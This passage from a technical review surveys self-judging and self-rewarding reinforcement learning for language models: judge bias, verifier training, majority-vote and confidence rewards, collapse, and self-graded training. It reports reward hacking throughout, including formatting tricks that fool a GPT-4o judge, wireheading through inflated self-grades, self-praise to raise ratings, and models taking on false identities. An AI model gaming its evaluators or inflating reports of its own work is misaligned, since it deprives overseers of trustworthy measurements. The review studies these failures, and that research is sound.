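Telling the judge to recompute the answer barely helped, and the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, that figure fell to 1.2%. The model could solve most of these problems, but seeing a proposed answer first had biased its working.

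This remedy requires the judge to solve each problem first, so it loses the advantage that checking an answer is easier than finding one. In the programming tasks, it made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse and an 8-billion-parameter one considerably better. Zhou also tried a stricter version as a training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. This version eliminated inflation but hardly changed accuracy.

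Simonds and colleagues also ran their Countdown training with an outside judge, GPT-4o, which is a different and much stronger model than the policy. GPT-4o resisted exploitation under various prompts, and they suggest that judges may improve faster than the methods for fooling them. Later evidence makes this look optimistic. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that was not used in Zhou's training accepted 77% of the wrong answers that the 4-billion-parameter policy had learned to write.

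GPT-4o can be misled too. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model that seemed to improve on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, although only 6.7% of the responses GPT-4o marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned to use headers, bullet points and bold text, which led GPT-4o to mark wrong answers correct. Other models trained in similar ways showed nothing unusual.

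### DeepSeekMath-V2: training the verifier

A final answer can't be used to judge a proof, because every step has to hold. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often declared flawed proofs valid, which left little gap between judging and writing proofs for training to exploit. The team created one by training a verifier on expert judgement.

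Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier lists a proof's faults and gives the proof a score s′. If the verifier's output follows the required format, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's score.

A verifier can still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The team therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, again on expert scores, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the verifier's score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the verifier's proof scores less accurate.

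The prover starts from the verifier's weights. It writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof, and its reward is

R = R_format · ( 0.76·R_Y + 0.24·R_Z )

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, s. R_Z rewards the prover for giving its own proof a score, s′, close to s. It is the accuracy of s′, 1 − |s′ − s|, multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for the prover's self-assessment. The table assumes a correct format and full marks from the meta-verifier.

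| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal error always gets a higher reward than hiding it, but a correct proof gets a much higher reward still. The best strategy is therefore to find and fix errors before finishing. Without this training, a prover asked to assess its own proof in the same response tended to call it correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws.

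As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to catch, which Simonds and colleagues blamed for their plateau. In response, Shao and colleagues spend more computation on checking. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier makes several checks of each analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier upholds enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets a 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. The team then trains the next verifier on the labelled proofs, starting from a model that combines the proving and verifying skills of the previous round.

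In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks. By then the system was close to self-reward, although the verifier had learned its standards from mathematicians.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It also reached gold-medal level on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, solving four problems and earning partial credit on a fifth. These results took a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, followed by up to 16 rounds of refinement. Human experts marked the final proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier that trained the model. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5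 Pro on easier problems, but this is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier marked those proofs.

### A frozen judge with limited influence

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, also use a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, but give it much less control over the reward. Their policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers mathematics questions about images. It makes eight attempts at each question, and every attempt earns the share of the eight that reached the same final answer, a softer form of treating the majority vote as a pseudo-label. The judge scores each attempt between 0 and 1 for correctness, reasoning and use of the image, and this score s scales the reward by

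g(s) = 1 + 0.2·σ(s − 0.95) − 0.2·σ(0.40 − s)

With these settings, g ranges only from 0.94 for the worst score to 1.03 for the best, so the judge can't reverse a vote. If four attempts give one answer and three give another, each of the four earns at least 0.47 and each of the three at most 0.39. The judge can only break ties and favour the better-argued attempts among those with the same answer.

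Even this small influence seems to matter. In the table, the scores are averages over two visual mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.65% |
| Judge's score alone | 24.20% |
| Majority vote | 24.45% |
| Answer frequency alone | 22.85% |
| Answer frequency scaled by the judge | 26.90% |
| The same, with rewards compared within each group of attempts | 27.55% |

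Using the judge's score alone made training unstable and the responses longer. On MathVision, the full method raised accuracy from 25.0% to 30.9%. Wu and colleagues used a version of the test with only 304 problems, so the gain is about 18 more correct answers. Across five benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 34.6% to 37.9%, about the same as the 37.7% from training on the correct answers.

The KL penalty was small (β = 0.01), and the policy's answers became less varied. The chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts fell from 57% to 54%, compared with 48% after training on majority votes. Wu and colleagues trace part of this loss to questions where most attempts agreed on a wrong answer and the judge also scored it highly. Training then reinforced the error, and the frozen judge could not learn to catch it.

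## Majority votes and confidence as rewards

Majority votes and confidence rewards both come from the policy's own outputs, so they change as the policy trains and add no information from outside the model.

### TTRL: training on the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of the test they were about to take, without the answers. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. The policy writes 64 attempts at each question, and software extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label â. The reward is

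r(x,y) = 1 if y ends in the answer â, and 0 otherwise

GRPO then trains the policy on 32 of the attempts. The tests are small, so training repeats each question many times. It made 80 passes through AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, it did almost as well as a copy trained on the true answers. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, going from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points on a test of graduate-level science.

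Some of the improvement probably came from tidier output. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each level separately. Its score rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. But before training it had scored lower on the easiest level than on the middle one (36.3%), so something other than mathematical difficulty was lowering its score. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training and 624 afterwards, and the limit was 3,072. Many of the answers before training may have been cut off at that limit.

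The trained models also beat the majority vote that had supplied their labels. On one set of competition problems, He and colleagues report that a majority vote among 1,024 attempts by the original 7-billion-parameter model was right 50.8% of the time, while single attempts by the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. Training that only moved the answers to each question toward their initial majority could not produce this gain, so training on some questions must have improved the answers to others.

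### Why wrong labels give mostly right rewards

When TTRL began on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". A wrong attempt should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever the label is a different answer, even if that label is also wrong. The original model's wrong answers were so scattered that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions. For the average to reach 92%, about 87% of the rewards on questions with a wrong label must have been correct.

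Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a question whose answer is 15.

| Attempts | Final answer | Reward given | Reward deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Five other wrong answers | 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight rewards are right, but GRPO gives the two attempts that end in 12 an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six, including the correct one, about −0.6. Training on this question alone would therefore make the policy more likely to give the wrong answer, 12.

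High reward accuracy is also easy to reach when most attempts are wrong. If a policy solves 13% of its problems, a scorer that gives every attempt 0 is right 87% of the time but provides no training signal. So the 92% figure alone can't explain why TTRL works.

### Errors that cancel across questions

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, look for the explanation in the whole batch. All questions share one set of weights, and each update sums the contributions of the questions in the batch. At practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that question. A wrong label therefore barely affects its own question, and wrong labels do damage only if many of them push the weights in the same direction.

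Wilson and colleagues found that the contributions of true labels to the update partly share a direction from question to question, while the errors of majority labels are about as unrelated in direction as those of random rewards. If 100 contributions of equal size point the same way, their sum is 100 times as long as one of them, but if their directions are unrelated, it is only about 10 times as long. In a large enough batch, the useful part of the update therefore outgrows the errors.

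To measure this, they computed two updates from the same attempts, one using majority labels and one using true labels. They compared the updates' directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. After correcting for finite-batch noise, they found a cosine of 1, within error, for all five models tested. In the first training batch of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 76 questions had a wrong majority label, and the update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

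The next table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, some flipped by a length rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels, more flipped by the length rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |

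The length rule flips the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, so every error pushes the model towards shorter answers. Random flips, like the random marking errors of a frozen judge, only shrink the update. If each reward is flipped with probability ε, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its original size, or 40% when ε is 0.3.

This also explains the improvement between questions. After 20 steps of training on majority labels, the 4-billion-parameter model's majority answer was correct on 13 of 66 hard problems where it had previously been wrong. That is about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce, and almost none of these problems were in the training data.

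Although the two kinds of training made matching updates at each step, their results differed over a whole run. On MATH-500, training on majority labels raised the accuracy of a single attempt by 23.7 points, and training on true labels raised it by 26.2. But the accuracy of a 64-attempt vote rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority labels, and to 84.5% with true ones. The errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. These runs lasted only 26 steps and used a single Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

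### Intuitor: training on confidence

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduce Intuitor, which replaces the vote with self-certainty. At each position t in an answer, the policy has a probability p_t(j) for every token j in its vocabulary of V tokens. Self-certainty is the average, over all positions, of the KL divergence from the uniform distribution U to the policy's prediction:

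KL( U, p_t ) = −(1/V) · Σ_j log( V · p_t(j) )

The score is 0 if the policy gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a prediction of 0.70 for one token and 0.10 for each of the others scores 0.43, and a prediction of 0.97 for one token and 0.01 for each of the others scores 2.08. Every token has equal weight in the sum, however unlikely it is, so a prediction of 0.97, 0.0298, 0.0001 and 0.0001 scores 4.1, even though the probability of the most likely token is still 0.97.

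Intuitor uses this score as the reward in GRPO and adds the usual KL penalty with β = 0.005. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and on programming, which was not part of this training.

| Reward | MATH-500 | School mathematics | Writing code | Predicting code output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
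| True answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding true answers on mathematics, and better on code. The advantage in writing code largely disappeared in larger models. Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty, scored 19.0% against 20.0% for true answers at 7 billion parameters, and 30.0% against 29.6% at 14 billion. The advantage also depended on the KL penalty. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 8.1% on writing code, while its MATH-500 score fell by 1.4 points.

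A confidence reward makes more similar errors across questions than a majority vote does, because it favours confident answers on every question. Wilson and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.90 between Intuitor's update and the true-label update for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, or 0.97 after correcting for answer length. For two instruction-tuned Llama models, the corrected similarity was only 0.76 to 0.79.

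### Sharpening when the reference moves

He and colleagues argue that majority-vote and confidence rewards both work by *sharpening*, or concentrating probability on outputs the model already favoured. This helps if the favoured answer is right and hurts if it is wrong.

If the policy gives one wrong answer to a question 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and various others 25%, the wrong answer wins the majority vote and gets a reward of 1. With β = 1, the KL-constrained optimum multiplies that answer's probability by e, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, the wrong answer's lead compounds.

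| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The right answer starts out almost as likely as the wrong one and ends up 23 times less likely. With a fixed reference, the probabilities would stop changing after the first round, at 0.64 for the wrong answer and 0.21 for the right one, because the same answer wins each vote and the optimum doesn't change.

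He and colleagues state a convergence theorem for this process. If the same answer wins every vote and its share of the probability rises at every step, that share converges to 1, and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step. In the limit, the policy produces only trajectories that end in the initial majority answer, in the same relative proportions as the reference did.

These assumptions are too weak for the conclusion. A share that rises at every step need not reach 1. It could go from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55 and 0.575, with each gain half the size of the last, and never pass 0.60. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to that round's optimum. Near the end, the gap then shrinks by a factor of at most

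1 − η · ( 1 − e^(−1/β) )

This equals e^(−1/β) only when η = 1, so the stated rate holds only if every update reaches its optimum exactly. With β = 1, the factor is 0.37 if η = 1 but 0.94 if η = 0.1. The rate also doesn't describe most of the paper's experiments, because their default setting has no KL term and the formula requires a positive β.

Whether the winner stays the same also depends on the number of attempts per vote. He et al. tested this on four problems with 1,024 attempts per vote, and the winner never changed in 50 steps. The winning answers' shares rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5%. The paper's ordinary training runs use only eight attempts per vote. With eight attempts, the right answer in the example above would beat the wrong one about 36% of the time and tie with it another 16%, if the other answers are all different. On close questions, luck in the early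 votes can therefore decide which answer the policy settles on.

The full proof covers only majority voting. For several confidence rewards, He and colleagues sketch a similar argument, but they say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. The theorem also applies to each question separately, so it can't explain the improvement between questions that Wilson and colleagues measured.

### What happened in longer training runs

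He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Early on, training on majority labels matched or beat training on true labels. Later, the policy's answers to the same problem agreed more and more often, while the accuracy of the rewards and of the answers fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of attempts and KL penalty, and performance eventually got worse in nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data, before performance collapsed.

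Training collapsed sooner with more attempts per vote. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16, but runs with eight or fewer did not collapse during the first pass. A larger vote identifies the policy's most likely answer more reliably, so it also pushes the policy more strongly toward that answer. Training also collapsed within 20 steps when the engineers split each batch into 64 updates, because most of those updates used rewards computed for an older version of the policy.

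A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse under majority voting by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic. He et al. attribute this to a conflict between the reward and the penalty. A simpler explanation is that β was too small. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^200, so almost all the probability would end up on that answer even with a fixed reference. GRPO rescales the rewards, which changes this number but not the conclusion. He et al. tested five rewards, and the penalty prevented collapse only for self-certainty.

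The five rewards failed in different ways.

| Reward | What raises the score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement on a final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Predictions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Few tokens, each very likely | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability per token | Predictable tokens | Repetition |
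| Low entropy at each token | Predictions with little spread | Repetition |

The length failure occurs because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has probability 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has probability 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has probability 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this bias toward short answers but introduces one toward repetition, since repeating a phrase makes the next token easy to predict and raises the average. Zhao and colleagues saw an extreme case when they rewarded low entropy in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which ended up printing the same character whatever the prompt.

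Majority voting can collapse just as completely. A policy that answers 0 to every question wins every vote and earns full reward without doing any mathematics. GRPO then gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so the reward can't move the policy away from that answer. The errors are also all in the same direction, which is when Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a collapse of this type, in which Qwen2.5-3B at first improved on science questions under majority voting, then converged on a single output after about 500 steps.

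In the same study, only models with extra mathematical pretraining improved under majority voting, and rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Rahman and colleagues trained for much longer than Zhao and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. One pass through Intuitor's 7,500 problems takes about 59 updates.

He and colleagues also use the collapse to test how much a model might gain from training on true answers. They train each model only on majority labels and count the steps until fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, which can happen only when nearly all attempts agree on wrong answers. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from later training on true answers. Counting the correct rewards still requires the true answers, but the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven models on them.

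### Small sets of questions

To study sharpening on single questions, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding average log-probability. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model assigned more probability to the answer it already favored.

Training on one question could still help with another. The team chose six problems on which the highest-scoring attempt was usually wrong and trained the model on each one alone. Its answers to two test problems nevertheless went from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems it had learned to answer correctly when trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to fix.

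Majority voting was much more stable on small sets of questions. In runs of 600 steps, training collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. With 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057, about half as much as with 512. In a separate run, training on a 40-problem competition test without its answers improved the model's scores on that test and another one. He et al. therefore consider test-time training a safe use of these rewards.

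These results suggest that training on a small set changes how the policy handles those questions without changing its general behaviour. GRPO may also limit the damage, because once all attempts at a question agree, their advantages are zero and the question stops affecting the weights. With 32 questions, this happens quickly. Wilson and colleagues had expected errors to accumulate when training returns to the same questions, but these results suggest that the risk is small when there are few questions.

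Small training sets are safe only in a limited sense, because a model can improve on other tests while its majority answers to the training problems are wrong. In one run, He and colleagues picked 32 problems where a wrong answer had won a 64-attempt vote with more than 40% of the votes. Training on them improved the model's scores on two other tests, but after 100 steps, every majority label on the 32 problems was wrong.

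### Frozen and updating confidence scorers

Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary Intuitor, which measures self-certainty with the current policy, with a version that used a frozen copy of the starting model. Around the 100th update, the policy trained with the frozen scorer began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. This text was very predictable to the frozen model, so the score rose while answers grew longer and accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when the current policy did the scoring.

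Updating the scorer doesn't always prevent this kind of failure. When Zhao and colleagues first tried Intuitor on a 7-billion-parameter model, it tended to solve the problem and then start on an unrelated one. Training reinforced this behavior, even though the scorer was updating. They got stable runs by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling 16 attempts instead of seven.

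Majority labels also work better when they come from the current policy. Wilson and colleagues relabelled one batch with answers from the frozen starting model. The frozen model's majority was right on 33% of questions, almost as often as the current policy's (35%). But its labels gave only 63% of the useful part of the true-label update, compared with 98% for the current policy's labels. Updating the labels as the policy changes keeps them suited to the policy and gives it no fixed target to exploit. But it also lets the policy's most common answers reinforce themselves, which is how the longer runs collapsed.

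### Better votes and outside information

An ensemble can outvote one model's mistakes if the other models make different ones. Suppose a second model also gives the right answer 35% of the time but favours a different wrong answer, at 40%. In a combined vote, the right answer gets 35% and each popular wrong answer about 20%, so the right answer wins. If both models favour the same wrong answer, that answer still wins. One method that He and colleagues list combines votes from several models and gives more weight to the more consistent ones. Another asks a single model the same question in different words, which takes less compute but can't correct a mistake the model makes however the question is worded.

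A majority vote also discards information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting treats all losing answers alike, although on hard questions the right answer is often one of them. A softer reward could instead be each answer's share of the vote. In the earlier example, with β = 1 and the other answers at 5% each, the right answer's probability would rise from 0.35 to 0.37 in the first round instead of falling to 0.21, but the most common wrong answer would still lead at 0.44. In the visual mathematics experiment described earlier, Wu and colleagues found that this softer reward alone barely improved accuracy.

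Selective methods reward an answer only when the vote is convincing. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) requires strong agreement before it labels an answer correct, and it also labels some answers wrong, which narrows the search without having to pick the correct answer. If negative labels eliminated the scattered answers in the example, the right answer's probability would rise to 0.47, and the popular wrong answer would not become more likely relative to it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adjusts its DPO training to the reliability of each question's vote. Both approaches help most when the policy is unsure, and neither can detect a mistake that the policy makes nearly every time.

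Correcting a confident mistake takes outside information, though perhaps not much. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a limited set of questions with known answers to train a second model, a "rectifier", to correct the rewards from a vote. The training emphasises cases where the majority is wrong or a minority is right. *TRUER* then freezes the rectifier and uses it on unlabelled questions. This improved both reward accuracy and model performance over plain TTRL in every configuration tested.

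They also found that most reward errors were wrong answers that received a positive reward. This is expected, because when the label is wrong, every attempt that matches it is wrongly rewarded and every correct attempt misses a reward. The winning answer is by definition at least as common as the correct one, so there are at least as many undeserved rewards as missed ones. The risk with TRUER is that the policy could learn to exploit a frozen rectifier, as it did with Intuitor's frozen scorer.

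A tool can supply outside information without any labelled answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle as the example, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and gains votes each round. The paper uses a tool's check to overturn that answer. This makes the method closer to training on verifiable rewards, but it works only where a suitable tool exists.

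Preparing the model beforehand can also help. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with written reasoning that led to correct answers. Majority voting then improved the model, more so if it had first been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Majority voting did not work after fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions.

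## Models that name their own reward

A policy whose reward is the grade it gives itself can raise that reward by writing a higher number, whereas a policy trained on votes or confidence can do so only by changing how it answers.

Researchers call this *wireheading*, which means controlling the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The word refers to a wire that stimulates the brain's reward centres directly, giving an animal the pleasure of food without eating. Wireheading is an extreme form of reward hacking because a policy that grades itself can give full marks to any answer, whereas a policy graded by a separate judge must still produce something the judge mistakes for good work, such as false calculations.

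### Why controlling the reward pays

Africa and Ting (2025) studied this incentive mathematically and then in small language models. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step and sees only part of its surroundings, for the mathematical analysis. They prove a dominance lemma that gives conditions under which the agent earns strictly more reward by controlling the reward channel than by working on the task.

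The idea behind such a proof is that no policy can earn more than the maximum reward. If some action sets the observed reward to its maximum, and honest work sometimes earns less, then a policy that always receives the maximum is optimal and beats every policy that sometimes doesn't.

Taking control may mean forgoing some reward at first, which makes the comparison closer. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, honest work earns 0.7 per step, and taking control requires one step with no reward but brings 1 at every step afterwards. If each later step counts for 90% of the one before, honest work is worth 7 in total and control is worth 9. If each later step counts for only 60% of the one before, honest work is worth 1.75 and control is worth 1.5. A language model that grades itself forgoes no reward to take control, because a high number is as easy to write as a low one.

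The lemma shows which policy earns more, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Here the policy is easy to find, because a model that already gives itself high grades some of the time only has to do so more often, and reinforcement learning is best at making that kind of change.

### Grades as rewards and grades without consequences

Africa and Ting tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on sentiment classification, arithmetic and summarisation, under three conditions. In the first, the reward came from outside the model. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade of itself was used as the reward.

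The last condition failed most clearly on summarisation. The self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, while measured accuracy was about 0.05. Accuracy was higher under the outside reward, at about 0.20, but still low, so even a good training signal did not make these models good at the task.

*Grade inflation*, the amount by which a model's grades exceed its accuracy, was 0.92 on summarisation and 0.20 on sentiment. As with Zhou's self-judging model, inflation can't exceed the error rate, so a model that is right 80% of the time can reach at most 0.20. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic, which limited its inflation there to 0.25. Sentiment and arithmetic may therefore have left less room for inflation, so the lower figure on sentiment doesn't show that the models graded it more honestly.

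The models still overrated themselves when the reward ignored their grades, with inflation of 0.55. Some of this inflation probably predates the training, since chat models already tend to rate their own work highly. Training on whole trajectories could add to it, because if high grades usually accompany correct answers, an outside reward for correctness also reinforces the high grades. The exact KL-constrained optimum would leave the grade for any given answer unchanged, but real training adjusts weights that all answers share, so grades could still rise.

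The formula for the optimum also helps to explain why rewarding the grade brings so little improvement. Write a trajectory as an answer y followed by a grade g. When the grade is the reward,

π(y,g) = π_ref(y,g) · exp(g/β) / Z

The multiplier depends only on g, so among trajectories with the same grade, every answer keeps the share it had at the start. Even under unlimited optimisation, the policy produces only what the starting model would have written and then given full marks. The answers would improve somewhat if the starting model's grades were a good guide to quality, but not if they were arbitrary. The formula predicts wasted training more than damage, but a real run can also make the answers worse, because nothing in the reward prevents this once every answer earns full marks.

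### Sixty runs of Qwen

An obvious remedy is to stop rewarding the model for writing a high number. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, this way with GRPO. After each answer, the model was given no criteria and chose a number from 0 to 9, which became the answer's reward. The reply containing the rating was rewarded only for giving a valid number, regardless of its value.

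Half of the 60 runs used a plain request to rate the answer. In the other half, the model was also told that it was in training and could "use this chance to shape" itself. Each run had 600 steps and used each of 2,400 prompts once, with 16 answers per prompt. Most prompts were about the model itself, including questions about AI risk, its welfare and its capacity for introspection. Others posed moral dilemmas.

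Each run produced different behavior. Some models claimed to have feelings much as a person would, and others expressed bliss or love for the universe. One type wrote as a Party loyalist, and another produced nonsensical strings of hyphenated words. Before training, the model always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. After training, it claimed identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

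Some models also learned to praise their own answers, in one case by announcing "a full Band 10/10". Training did not reward the models for choosing high ratings, but each model read its answer before rating it, so praise in the answer could raise the rating.

All the runs began with the same weights and saw the same prompts in the same order, so differences among runs with the same rating request must have come from chance in sampling, which training then amplified. The usual GRPO formula makes this amplification easy because it divides by the spread of ratings within the group. If 15 of 16 answers get a 9 and the last gets an 8, the 15 each have an advantage of +0.26 and the last has −3.87. The advantages would be the same if the last rating were 0, so a meaningless one-point difference can affect the policy as much as a nine-point one.

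The ratings varied little even before training. When Zhong asked the untrained model to grade 248 of its own answers, it output a single number for only 71 of them, and 42 of those numbers were 9. Part of the early training must have taught it to output a number at all.

A persona could spread because the model rated answers in that voice more highly, or by luck, since each update used only 64 answers. The formula for the optimum can in principle distinguish these causes, because it implies that a trait initially spreads at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. A trait uncorrelated with the ratings should therefore stay equally common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such selection pressures, and tests it on several training pipelines. A similar measurement of the 60 runs could show which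 personas spread because of the ratings.

### What the personas are evidence of

Zhong presents the work mostly as a toy project and did not test most design choices separately. The untrained model always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. After training, many checkpoints claimed feelings or consciousness, and a few claimed to suffer. However, many checkpoints also answered "Yes" to almost any question. This is an important confounder for the claims about feelings, so Zhong also reports results without those checkpoints. The remaining checkpoints were largely consistent across questions, so random noise is unlikely to explain all of their claims.

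But consistency doesn't make the claims true. The same training led some models to claim falsely that they were Llama-3, and it directly shaped answers to questions about feelings. If an emotional answer happened to get a 9 and a denial got an 8, the policy moved toward emotional answers. Zhong thinks the welfare of a model with 2 billion parameters probably doesn't matter morally, but stresses how poorly anyone understands the question.

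New personas can also appear without self-reward. *What am I, if not an AI?* describes Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after training with an outside judge, whose reward gave 60% of its weight to how the model referred to itself as an AI, and 20% each to engagement and a coherent identity. Mistral became much the same person in every run, a Catholic who was usually an American immigrant or the child of immigrants, though the name changed. Llama's characters varied more, but all were outdoorsy, working-class Americans. The comparison with the Qwen runs, where nobody chose a direction for the persona, is loose because the models and prompts differ. It suggests that the outside judge's reward set the general direction, toward a human identity, and the details came from the models.

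Anthropic's *persona selection model* is a possible explanation for why training brings out such characters so easily. In this account, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate a vast range of characters, real and fictional, and the assistant that users meet is one of them. Training that favours a slightly different voice could then bring out a whole character, with opinions and a biography that no reward specified. This fits the loyalists and the outdoor types well but not the hyphenated nonsense, which looks more like ordinary damage to the model's language.

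### Rewarding the grade or only the answer

In both experiments, the policy being trained does the grading, so the grader changes during training. When Africa and Ting used the grade as the reward, the training signal, or gradient, from a high grade reinforced the act of writing that grade, whereas in the Qwen runs a high rating reinforced only the answer that came before it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of a model's answers are plain and 10% boast of their own quality. The model gives a score of 1 to half of the plain answers and 90% of the boastful ones, and 0 to the rest. The table shows the KL-constrained optimum with β = 0.2, calculated for the design that rewards only the answer by assuming that the model's way of grading stays fixed.

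| Training | Boastful answers | Full marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 54% |
| Rewarding the grade | 17% | 99% |
| Rewarding only the answer | 45% | 68% |

Rewarding the grade inflates it enormously but changes the answers little, because the policy gets as much reward for writing 1 under a plain answer as for boasting. Rewarding only the answer removes that option, so the policy has to change the text that users read to get more reward. As β decreases, the share of boastful answers approaches 100% under this design, but it never exceeds 17% when the grade is the reward.

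This may be why Africa and Ting saw mostly inflated grades, while the Qwen runs produced strange personas and self-praise. The tasks could also explain part of the difference, since arithmetic leaves less room for a persona than questions about the model's nature do.

A KL penalty would also affect the two designs differently. Of the 71 single numbers that untrained Qwen gave, 59% were 9s. If that share held for every answer, always giving a 9 would add only about 0.53 nats of KL divergence, because only one token changes. A new persona changes the wording throughout, so even at 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer would diverge by 10 nats. With β = 0.1 and the raw ratings as rewards, the penalty is about 0.05 rating points for the inflated grade and 1 point for the persona. A KL penalty of ordinary size would therefore do little to prevent wireheading through the grade, but it could limit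 a change of persona.

### What the scores mean

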